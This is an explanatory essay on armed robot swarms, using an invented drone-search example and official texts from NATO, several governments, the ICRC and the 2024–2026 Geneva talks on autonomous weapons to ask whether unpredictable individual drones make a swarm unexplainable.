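# Robot swarms in war: can a weapon be explainable when its individual machines are unpredictable?

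## What a robot swarm is and what the dispute is about

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by following local rules and exchanging information with each other, without a person steering each one. Engineers took the idea from ants, birds and fish. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas, guard perimeters and attack air defences with more machines than the defender can shoot down. A single operator gives the swarm its task and supervises it, while software on each machine determines that machine's next move. Nobody can predict that move with confidence, even when the swarm does its job reliably.

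The dispute is about whether a robot swarm can meet the standards that governments have set for military AI. Daniel Trusilo describes both sides in *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, a November 2022 post on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute. Opponents may argue that unpredictable behaviour by individual robots (the micro level) removes the explainability or transparency that documents such as NATO's AI principles require. Proponents may argue that the behaviour or result of the swarm as a whole (the macro level) is more reliable and robust, which makes a swarm "the logical choice for real-world conflicts". Trusilo considers both positions valid, "depending on the level at which one assesses the use case".

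With the words "may argue", Trusilo was sketching two positions, and quoted nobody who holds them. Actual critics differ somewhat from the opponent in that sketch. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that users must be able to foresee an attack's effects on the target and its surroundings, and to account for the result afterwards. This requirement applies mostly at the macro level. Users do not have to understand every mechanism, just as a driver does not have to understand a combustion engine. Kayser and Pletsch worry that interactions among many weapons make the whole swarm's actions harder to predict, and that one drone's malfunction can spread to others. The Nation (2024) went further and warned that weapons that communicate with each other would eventually produce tactics nobody had scripted.

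On the other side, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi claims that swarms recover from unexpected events more easily than a single complex robot and have no single point of failure.

### The Hunter 2-S

Trusilo's example is the Hunter 2-S, an attack drone from Halcon, a company in the Emirati defence group EDGE, which presented it at an Abu Dhabi trade show in February 2022. The winged drone is launched from the ground, has a wingspan of 1.44 metres and weighs at most 8 kilograms at take-off (EDGE, 2022). The drones share information to hold their relative positions and to engage targets, such as parked fighter jets or a convoy of armoured vehicles. *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (Nasu, 2022) quotes Halcon's chief executive, Saeed Al Mansoori, as saying that once the target is identified, the drones decide among themselves how many are needed to destroy it, and then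 dive. Trusilo expects that such a swarm will use its individual drones in innovative and therefore unpredictable ways, and that this can make the swarm more reliable because the defender will find it harder to stop.

All of this rests on the maker's claims, and EDGE's announcement gives no trial results, hit rate or description of the algorithm. Nasu, a law professor at the United States Military Academy, said he was working from limited public information. He assumed that the weapon destroys by impact and scatters few fragments, but Kayser and Pletsch list the same drone with a 2-kilogram fragmentation warhead. He also understood that a human operator selects the target, so the drones would determine only how many of them attack, and which ones. Four years later EDGE was still looking for swarm software. Zawya's *SIRBAI partners with EDGE to advance AI-powered swarming capabilities* (2026),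 a company press release, announces an agreement to "explore" using one supplier's software across EDGE's drones. It claims "operational readiness" but gives no figures. TII's chief executive was one of the two signatories, so the institute's praise of swarms comes from an interested party.

In the example, the attacker benefits because the gunner cannot predict a drone's path, but the critics object to the operator being unable to predict it. A swarm could be unpredictable to the gunner and still predictable enough to the operator, who may have run the same software thousands of times in simulation. Any claim about predictability therefore has to specify who is predicting.

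### How a swarm searches an area

An invented case shows where the unpredictability comes from. Twenty drones have to photograph a square of land that their maps divide into 400 cells. Each drone stores its own count of how often any drone has searched each cell, and each runs the same rules for choosing among the cells to its north, east, south and west:

1. Keep distance: rule out any cell that would bring the drone too close to another.
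2. Of the cells that remain, move to the least-searched.
3. If cells tie, match the neighbours: take the cell closest to the average heading of the drones within radio range. If they still tie, pick at random.

On arrival, the drone photographs the cell, raises its count by one and broadcasts the new count to the drones in range. Real designs use the same elements. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) describes virtual "pheromones", named after ants' scent trails, that steer robots towards or away from further search of an area. She also notes that engineers add some randomness so that the robots do not all do the same thing at once.

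Drone 7 has come from the west. Its map shows one search each for the cells to the west and south and none for the cells to the north and east. North and east tie, and the drone goes east because its neighbours are flying that way.

In the new cell, north, east and south are all at zero. The neighbours' heading would again favour east, but a gust has pushed drone 5 close to the eastern cell, so the distance rule excludes east. North and south are equally far from the neighbours' heading, so the choice between them is random, and the draw comes out south.

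For the third move, drone 7's map shows one search for each adjacent cell except the southern one, which has none. Drone 3 photographed that cell a minute ago, but its message never reached drone 7, so drone 7 goes south and photographs the cell again. If the message had arrived, all four cells would have tied and drone 7 would have flown east.

A neighbour's position, a gust, a random draw and a lost message have each changed drone 7's path. On an open grid, a drone that moves one cell at a time can be in any of 16 cells after three moves and any of 121 after ten. To work out which cell drone 7 is in, an observer would need to know every gust, random draw and lost message up to that moment, both for drone 7 and for its neighbours, whose paths depend on their own neighbours.

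The drones still search all the land. A cell that no drone has visited stands at zero on every map, because no drone has broadcast a search of it. Counts elsewhere rise with each visit, which pushes drones outwards, and sooner or later one of them reaches the neglected cell. Gusts and lost messages slow the search and produce duplicate photographs, but they don't leave any cell permanently unsearched. A false record is more dangerous. If drone 7's satellite navigation places it one cell too far east, it will log a search that never took place and pass the error on to its neighbours.

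The argument is short only because the rules are so simple. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour. In practice, according to Verbruggen, programmers make small changes to the algorithm and repeat the experiment until the group does what they want.

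### Swarms and their look-alikes

Researchers have no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use the term for multi-robot systems in which robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Experts they cite disagree on the minimum size, with some accepting two machines as a swarm and others requiring at least forty.

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, compare three sights that look alike: more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in Chicago, a light show in which drones form the image of a bird, and a flock of starlings. Most people agree that the starlings are a swarm and the ducks are not. Engineers tend to call the light show a swarm, while biologists tend not to. Vega and Nowzari suggest that what makes a group a swarm is the process behind its behaviour, not how the behaviour looks. *Signaling and Social Learning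 in Swarms of Robots* (2024) includes the process in its definition of a swarm, in which robots coordinate without central control and each senses and acts only in its immediate surroundings.

By that standard much of what the press calls a swarm drops out, and most of it drops out of the dispute too.

Verbruggen calls drones "proto-swarms" when they are launched together at one target but do not coordinate with each other. One can ask whether each drone is predictable and explainable, just as one would for a weapon used alone.

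In a pre-programmed light show, anyone with the flight file can look up where every drone should be at every second. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that these drones had no decision-making autonomy, because an external computer commanded each one.

Drones that take all their orders from one central computer are closer to being a swarm, and policy papers often count them as one, though many roboticists do not. The central program may be hard to explain, particularly if it was produced by machine learning, but there is still one program to inspect and one log to read, as with any other military AI system. Such a group is easier to plan for, but it depends on its central computer.

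The dispute properly concerns the remaining kind, decentralised swarms. The operator can broadcast one command to the whole group, which UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* calls ensemble-level control, and the machines work out the rest. They may do so by consensus, through votes or auctions, or by what Verbruggen calls emergent coordination, in which each machine responds to those around it, as in the search above. She judges decentralised swarms the most resistant to disrupted communications, but also less predictable than centralised ones. Both effects arise because there is no central machine that an enemy could destroy or an inspector could examine to find the plan. A vote at least produces a tally that can be recorded, whereas emergent coordination produces only a large number of small reactions.

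An onlooker can rarely tell which kind is in the air. Kayser and Pletsch say that most of what passes for swarming at public shows and military demonstrations is remote control or a fixed route. Al Mansoori's description of the Hunter 2-S, for example, suggests that the drones decide by consensus, but a lead drone that assigned the attackers would look the same from the ground.

### The terms, applied to the search

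*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes *emergent behaviour* as swarm-level order that no robot's program directly encodes and no central controller prescribes. Vega and Nowzari distinguish three grades. In nominal emergence, it is clear how the parts produce the whole, as in a clock. In weak emergence, the whole clearly comes from the parts, but how it does so is unclear, as in a flock of starlings. In strong emergence, the whole does not reduce to the parts, and their example is consciousness. The search swarm is an example of weak emergence. *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025), a paper from Finabel, an organisation of European land armies, says that emergence can improve operations or bring unintended consequences.

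The figures in the table are invented, like the search itself.

| Term | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Micro level | The behaviour of a single robot in the swarm | Drone 7 turns south on its second move |
| Macro level | The behaviour or result of the swarm as a whole | The drones photograph 390 of the 400 cells in half an hour |
| Emergent behaviour | Group behaviour that arises from interactions between parts and that one cannot easily foretell from the parts taken singly | The drones spread out over the land, though no rule mentions spreading out |
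| Predictability | How well a stated person can say beforehand what a system will do, at a stated level and in stated conditions | The operator can forecast the coverage but not drone 7's tenth cell |
| Reliability | The probability that a system performs a stated task in stated conditions for a stated time | In light wind the swarm covers 95% of the cells within half an hour on 98 flights out of 100 |
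| Robustness | The ability to keep performing when parts fail or conditions change | After the loss of four drones, the other sixteen finish the job in about 38 minutes |
| Explainability | Whether a stated person can get correct and usable reasons for what a system did or will do | The operator learns that drone 5 blocked the way east and that a random draw then favoured south |
| Transparency | Whether the workings, data and state of a system are open to those who must judge or operate it | An inspector can read the rules, and the operator can see every drone's position |
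| Traceability | Whether one can reconstruct afterwards the steps and data that led to an output | Each drone stores its map, messages and random draws, so an investigator can replay the turn |

Vega and Nowzari's notation defines the relation between the two levels exactly. P stands for the paths of all the drones, and M is a number computed from P, here the share of cells photographed after half an hour. The swarm shows a given group behaviour whenever M falls within a set range, say from 0.95 to 1. A vast number of different sets of paths put M in that range, so an operator who cannot predict P may still be able to predict M. How reliable that prediction is depends on how the paths vary from flight to flight.

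### How the properties come apart

Predictability, reliability, robustness and explainability sound like a package, and small changes to the search are enough to separate them.

If the drones flew fixed lanes instead of following the rules, and their batteries died before they finished the last lanes, every path would be predictable but the group would fail every time. Better batteries would make the group reliable, at least in calm weather with all twenty drones flying. It still would not be robust, because losing one drone would leave that drone's lane unphotographed. If the original rule-following swarm had poor cameras, it might only ever get usable pictures of 80% of the cells. Given enough time, it may reach that 80% with sixteen drones as well as with twenty, which would make it robust even though it never reaches the 95% the task requires.

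A swarm's behavior can be explainable without being predictable, and the reverse is also possible. Nobody could have predicted Drone 7's turn south, yet it can be explained completely from the drone's log. If a neural network trained by trial and error replaced the rules, the operator could forecast coverage very well after a thousand flights, but nobody could explain any particular turn.

Researchers in the field acknowledge some of this. *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (Cheraghi, Shahzad and Graffi, 2021) counts robustness among the properties that define a swarm, but the drawbacks it lists include single robots acting differently from the rest of the group and the difficulty of combining simple robots into a system that is certain to reach its goals.

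Reliability also depends on which result one counts. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon should be called reliable only for a given task and a given user. A swarm might destroy the convoy in 98 attacks out of 100 but also hit a bus in some of those 98. The defender's figure would be correct, but it would not answer the critics' question about the target's surroundings. Both results are at the macro level, so choosing that level cannot by itself settle the dispute.

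Traceability is easier for a search than for an attack. Verbruggen mentions that a weapon system could log every decision for its operators to assess after use. A search drone returns with its log, but a drone that dives into its target destroys any part of the log it has not already transmitted, and an enemy can block the transmission by jamming the radio link.

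## What official principles and treaty texts require

The critic in Trusilo's sketch relies on a principle that NATO adopted in October 2021 as part of its AI strategy. The principle, "Explainability and Traceability", requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and lists reviews of methods, sources and procedures among the ways to achieve this. It does not specify who has to understand an application, or whether a swarm of twenty drones counts as one application or twenty. It also does not require anyone to predict what the drones will do. NATO's separate principle on reliability covers performance, and requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them. NATO kept its principles when it revised the strategy in July 2024.

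A duty to predict each drone's moves would have to come from elsewhere: national rules, the law of armed conflict, or the texts on autonomous weapons that diplomats have been negotiating in Geneva.

### National rules

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "Traceable", requires that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". An engineer who knows a swarm's rules, how its developers arrived at them and how commanders will use the swarm could meet that standard without being able to predict where any particular drone will turn next.

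The "governable" principle is harder to apply to swarms. It requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The more natural meaning of "unintended" is that the designers and commanders did not want the behaviour. The drones may then do things nobody predicted, but somebody has to notice when the group starts behaving in an unwanted way and be able to stop it. If "unintended" instead meant "not written into any robot's program", it would cover all emergent behaviour, including the spreading out that makes the search work.

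The department's rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, still cites the January 2023 edition. The directive requires tests to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must complete its engagements within the time frame and area that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators".

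These requirements limit the result, but a drone may take any path inside the area and before the deadline. The reference to adaptive adversaries makes the test harder, because a swarm that performs as anticipated in a calm simulation may not do so once the enemy starts jamming its radios. The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a vote among the drones cannot replace that judgement.

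The British policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2022) requires that AI-enabled systems "and their outputs" be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive that turns the policy's principles into instructions for its staff. Most AI systems have an obvious output, such as a forecast or a label, which a person reads. The output of a search swarm could be the finished set of photographs, or it could be every one of the thousands of turns the drones made during the search. The ministry is unlikely to have meant every turn, since its policy concedes that absolute transparency about the workings of each system is neither desirable nor practicable.

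*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), Australia's best-known document on the subject, comes closest to addressing the micro level of individual machines, but only after the event. Under "traceability", one of its five topics, the question is how people record the actions of AI. A drone's turn is an action, so a full record would include it. However, the document reports on a workshop and does not state government policy.

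Three of these four countries and organisations rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none of the four defines whether people have to understand the whole swarm or each drone. A defender of swarms can therefore claim compliance by treating the group as the system, while a critic who counts each drone as a system can deny it. Trusilo's conclusion that both sides are right, depending on the level, reflects the wording of the principles as much as how swarms work.

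### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, has proposed the clearest rule. In May 2021 it called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects. It would not cover a swarm whose drones fly unpredictable paths but always destroy only the convoy. A single drone with a fixed and fully known program could be prohibited if its user sent it into a street without knowing who would be there. The effects must also be capable of being "explained", so a swarm run by a neural network might have predictable enough effects and still be prohibited, depending on how much explanation is "sufficient".

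Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, asking how people can limit a weapon they cannot predict. He noted that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, civilians may enter the area, and the weapon may meet a situation that nobody anticipated. These examples all concern changes in the surroundings, which would cause trouble for a perfectly predictable machine too. Software can also partly limit an unpredictable machine by confining a drone to a square kilometre, even though nobody can predict where in that square it will be. This is enough only if the square contains nothing that the law protects, and to know that, the commander has to predict the surroundings.

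### The effects clause in the Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met under the treaty for a total of 30 days to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those steps. The group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on.

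The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which states had provisionally agreed on by 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of LAWS if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as required by international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. A companion clause recommends that states ensure the effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". States can do so by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake by itself. The words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" do not appear in the draft.

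In an attack on a convoy, the companion clause requires the commander to be able to anticipate what the swarm will hit, where, during what period and with how many warheads. The clause covers effects, so the commander need not predict each drone's route. But it still applies to individual machines, because a drone that leaves the group and hits a bus has produced an effect. Suppose that each of twenty drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking outside the permitted area, and that the faults are unrelated. At least one drone will do so in about one attack in fifty. The commander must know that figure and judge whether the law allows the risk, but need not know which drone it will be.

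The draft also recommends that the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A swarm that reassigns drones after losses stays within its parameters, but one that learns in flight to look for a new kind of target does not. Under the draft, states should also ensure, through testing and training, that people understand what LAWS can and cannot do and what effects to expect, and should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

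The draft's effects clause is arguably binding law already. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks that use means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. Panama's delegate told the group in September 2026 that the clause reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The recommendations on testing and interfaces had a weaker status. The chair had introduced the draft's part on testing as a list of things that states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots objected to that phrase in *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the group's March session, because it wanted the text to become a binding treaty.

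### The fight over four words

When the experts met for their final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the draft had a new paragraph, 40(c), that required lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of one long session on the paragraph. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which has no official status and garbles some of the speeches.

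Ukraine, which had more experience of using drones in war than most states in the room, wanted to keep predictability and reliability in the paragraph. Its delegate said it reflected "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user, and anyone responsible in the chain of command, must have an interest in both. Mexico argued that predictability, explainability and traceability are the basis for human control and accountability. It also wanted states to test weapons in conditions as unpredictable as real combat. Spain called the terms cornerstones of compliance with IHL.

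Other delegations accepted the terms but asked how much of each quality the text would require. Singapore reported that several states, including the United Arab Emirates, where the maker of the Hunter 2-S is based, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability applied. France had proposed inserting "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Australia, Singapore and Japan supported the proposal. Australia's delegate pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings. In Australia's view, a system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within the law.

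The word "sufficiently" matters more for swarms than for most weapons. If a system must simply be "predictable", a critic can object that no one can predict what an individual drone will do. That objection is not enough if the system must be "sufficiently predictable to inform human judgement", because the critic must also show that a commander's decision depends on that drone's next turn.

The delegations also applied the words to different things. Peru spoke of the traceability and explainability of a system's *effects*. The United Kingdom proposed that "performance, behaviour and outputs" be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using the system. The British wording would have come closer to the micro level than anything else states said in the sitting, because a swarm's behaviour could include that of its members. But it concerned explanation, not prediction.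 For prediction, the UK also wanted the qualifier "sufficiently" and a reference to "anticipated" effects.

Britain also wanted to drop "traceable". Its delegate said that in technical usage the term refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. She considered this so close to explainability that one word would do. The two are easier to separate for a swarm. Complete logs from twenty drones make the attack traceable, but a commander who has every drone's positions, messages and random draws doesn't yet have an explanation of the attack.

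Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed dropping the terms "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" and putting their substance into other paragraphs. The draft already contained most of that substance. The ban on weapons whose effects no one can anticipate "essentially means predictability", and the paragraphs on testing, bias and stable performance cover reliability. The requirement that people understand the anticipated effects covers explainability. Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the draft, so the speaker suggested a new sentence under which states would keep operational logs good enough to review how the weapon had functioned.

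No one at the sitting mentioned swarms or asked whether "the system" in paragraph 40(c) meant a group of machines or each machine in it.

### What the states adopted

On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch presented a revised draft that still contained the disputed words. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning, and he had added a clarification to try to bridge the gap. He had also weakened the opening of the paragraph so that states would no longer have to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects, only that they *can* understand them, because actual understanding is "difficult to ensure". He had shortened the paragraph on investigating incidents, where Utrecht had wanted its sentence on logs, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

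The group adopted its report the following night. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer contains the words predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In den Bosch's own summary of the report, which he gave to a preparatory meeting a week later, is consistent with this. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the measures for reducing risk depend on people being able to understand how LAWS will be used and what effects to expect. He used none of the four words, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because a summary can omit things. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. In Reuters' *States reach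 agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the director of Stop Killer Robots said that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

If Human Rights Watch is right, the draft lost words that had been added within the previous nine months, which returned the states roughly to their December 2025 position on this point. The effects clause probably survived, because Utrecht had placed it in paragraph 32, and on the last evening Türkiye still listed that paragraph among the provisions worded as obligations. On Utrecht's analysis, the text still requires predictable effects in different words but has lost traceability, which is a serious loss for weapons that destroy their own logs when they hit.

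Türkiye also put its reading of the text on record, and parts of that reading favour swarms. According to the United Nations transcript of that sitting, its delegate said that the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", and the turns that drone 7 makes are navigation. She added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, which limits what an outside inspector could demand for transparency. She spoke for one state, but no delegation replied when the chair asked for further comments.

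### One weapon or many

Whether an effects clause applies to the swarm or to each drone depends on what counts as one weapon. The December 2025 draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". In the 2026 blog post "Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" (*EJIL: Talk!*, *European Journal of International Law*), Sari explains that functional integration implied that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, since the battery can fire without the data.

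Under that test, the result would have depended on whether the drones in a swarm need one another. If scout drones find the targets and other drones strike them, the attackers cannot work without the scouts, so the whole group is one weapon. If twenty identical drones could each find and strike a target alone, there would be a case for treating them as twenty weapons that exchange messages.

The adopted definition, in paragraph 25 of the report, drops functional integration and refers to weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a network of sensors and weapons, the machines that spot, confirm and strike a target may change from one engagement to the next, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. Sari was writing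 about networks in general, but his description also fits a decentralised swarm. Under the new wording, both of the swarms above seem to qualify as one system.

They may also qualify as many. A combination can consist of "one or more" weapons, so a drone that can identify, select and engage a target by itself meets the definition alone, and a group of such drones meets it again. The definition does not say which reading takes priority, and the choice has practical results:

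- **Anticipating effects.** For one system, the commander has to anticipate what the swarm will hit. For twenty, the commander has to anticipate what each drone will hit, although "one of these ten trucks, or nothing" might be enough.
- **Limiting engagements.** A limit of five autonomous engagements allows a single system five strikes. Twenty systems with the same limit could make a hundred.
- **Legal review.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. If the drone is the weapon, reviewers could approve it without ever examining the group. If the swarm is the weapon, they have to examine how the drones interact, and perhaps do so again when the swarm grows from twenty machines to two hundred.

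The mixed swarm gives a further reason to prefer the one-system reading. Neither its scout nor its attacker can identify, select and engage a target alone, so if they were counted separately, neither would be a LAWS, and a state could escape the rules by dividing the task between two machines. Sari sees a drawback to this reading. Since paragraph 25 depends on what a system is *capable* of, equipment that is not itself a weapon may need a legal review because it might feed data to one.

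Paragraph 25 may not cover Trusilo's example. Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded that the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping that the personnel behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have named only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the system remains a LAWS. By implication, a swarm that personnel send against a formation they have picked out falls outside the definition. Nasu understood that a human operator selects the target for the Hunter 2-S. If the operator picks one particular convoy and the drones only divide its vehicles among themselves, the elements agreed in Geneva would not apply, and only the general law of armed conflict would. If the operator sends the same drones to find armoured vehicles in a valley, the elements would apply.

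### The mandate of November 2026

The elements are not legally binding. Reuters reported that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

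The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in the early hours of 21 November without a binding agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The states settled on two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

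The ICRC said the same day that it "regrets" the outcome. It again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. It pointed to a resolution from a month earlier, in which 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations. However, the states that would have to accept a ban on unpredictable weapons have apparently taken the word "predictable" out of their own text.

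None of these texts requires anyone to predict the next move of a single robot in a swarm. Those that deal with prediction apply it to effects or to how a system functions. Individual moves are covered mainly by the records that the Australian method recommends and, on a broad reading, by the British references to "outputs" and "behaviour". Critics can still argue that this is the wrong level, but not that existing rules already require predicting each robot's moves. A high rate of destroyed targets is not enough to satisfy the effects clause, because the clause also covers whatever else the swarm hits.

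| Text | What people must be able to understand or anticipate | Level | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Effects, which the attacker must be able to limit | Effects of the attack | Yes, on its parties |
| US AI principles (2020) | Technology, development and methods of use | System | Department policy |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Functioning in realistic conditions; time and area of engagements | System and its effects | Within the department |
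| NATO principles (2021, kept in 2024) | "AI applications" | Undefined; either level possible | No, a political commitment |
| UK policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Systems "and their outputs" | System; single moves only on a broad reading | Within the ministry |
| Australian method (2021) | Actions of AI, through records | Could include single machines, but only afterwards | No |
| ICRC proposal (2021, call for a ban repeated in 2026) | Effects, which users must be able to understand, predict and explain | Effects | No, a proposal |
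| GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) | Effects; capabilities and limitations | Effects and system | No |
| Paragraph 40(c) (draft, September 2026) | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | System or effects, depending on the delegation | No; apparently deleted |
| Adopted CCW elements (September 2026) | Use and anticipated effects, which people "can" understand | Effects; the system may be a whole swarm | No |

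## Whether unpredictable parts make an unexplainable whole

Existing rules do not require anyone to predict each robot's next move, but a critic can argue that they should. The critic must then explain how one drone's behaviour supports a conclusion about the whole swarm, and the defender must explain why that behaviour can be ignored. Trusilo's post for the Lieber Institute states each side's case in a sentence or two, and the steps below give the full reasoning.

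### The critics' argument

1. Nobody can predict with confidence what a single drone in the swarm will do next.
2. If nobody can predict what a drone will do, nobody can explain it.
3. To explain what the swarm did, one has to explain what each drone did.
4. So nobody can explain what the swarm did.
5. Armed forces should use only weapons whose behaviour somebody can explain.
6. So armed forces should not use swarms.

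Trusilo accepts the first premise, which holds for any decentralised swarm. But an action that could not be predicted can still be explained afterwards. Anyone can explain drone 7's turn south from the drone's log, although nobody could have predicted it. Accident investigators likewise explain skids that no driver foresaw.

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) discusses a similar case, taken from a UNIDIR report by Holland Michel, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Nobody knows what is in the tunnels, so nobody can list the drone's actions in advance, however reliable it is. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, replies that this is just as true of a soldier sent into the same tunnels, and even of a computer that has exactly one output for every input. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether people can predict what the machine will do *given* certain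 inputs. Drone 7 does well on that test, because an engineer who knows its map and its neighbours' positions can predict its next move, or the two moves it will pick between at random.

The test is harder for the group, because most of each drone's input comes from what its neighbours have just done. To predict how the group will behave in a given wind and against a given enemy, the engineer has to simulate all the drones together, and repeat the simulation many times because it includes random draws. The result is a statistical prediction, with a range of outcomes and a probability for each.

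A critic could instead object that an explanation given after the attack doesn't help a commander decide whether to launch. This is a better argument than the one about prediction, since explainability includes reasons for what a system *will* do. Wood doubts that anyone can usefully explain a machine's individual decisions in advance. The explanation would have to list everything that might affect them, down to the angle of approach and the light, and a list short enough to read would leave out things that matter. But the commander may not need reasons for individual moves. Before launch, a commander can be told that the drones will cover the whole area because each one heads for the least-searched cell nearby, an explanation that doesn't refer to any particular drone.

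Whether that kind of reason is enough depends on premise 3, that explaining the whole requires explaining every part. Rushby points out in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that people often describe a system in different terms from its components, as when they speak of the temperature of a gas rather than the velocities of its atoms. A mechanic can explain why a tyre hardens in the sun without tracking individual molecules.

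The gas comparison works for what a swarm usually does, but not for a particular event. Suppose a swarm destroys a convoy and drone 12 hits a bus on the next road. The rules and the task explain why the swarm destroyed the convoy, but to explain why drone 12 hit the bus, an investigator needs the drone's images, the messages it received and the label it gave the bus. Premise 3 is therefore false for the mission and close to true for the accident. Much of the case made by critics who care mostly about accidents still holds, but it supports demanding records from each drone rather than banning unpredictable drones.

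### Emergence as a danger in its own right

Some critics base their case on the group rather than the single drone. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025), a media scholar at Paderborn University, argues that military planners copied swarms from nature for their adaptability and took on the risks along with it. The members of a swarm influence each other in ways that let a small local change have a disproportionately large effect on the group. This makes the swarm both adaptable and hard to predict. Hälterlein quotes a US Defense Science Board study, which found that it would be difficult to know beforehand whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

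He argues that things can go wrong among the robots, between the robots and an operator whose commands have unexpected effects, and between the robots and surroundings that the designers did not anticipate. He concludes that neither a human who can abort the mission nor programming in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks. If he is right, defenders of swarms gain nothing by discussing the group instead of the single drone.

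"Eliminate" is a very high standard, though. No safeguard eliminates the risk that a pilot attacks the wrong building. The important question is how large the risk is, and Hälterlein, who worked from policy papers, company statements and robotics articles, gives no estimate. Also, not every swarm magnifies small disturbances. The search swarm, for example, absorbs gusts and lost messages. For some sets of rules, mathematicians can calculate how the group will behave.

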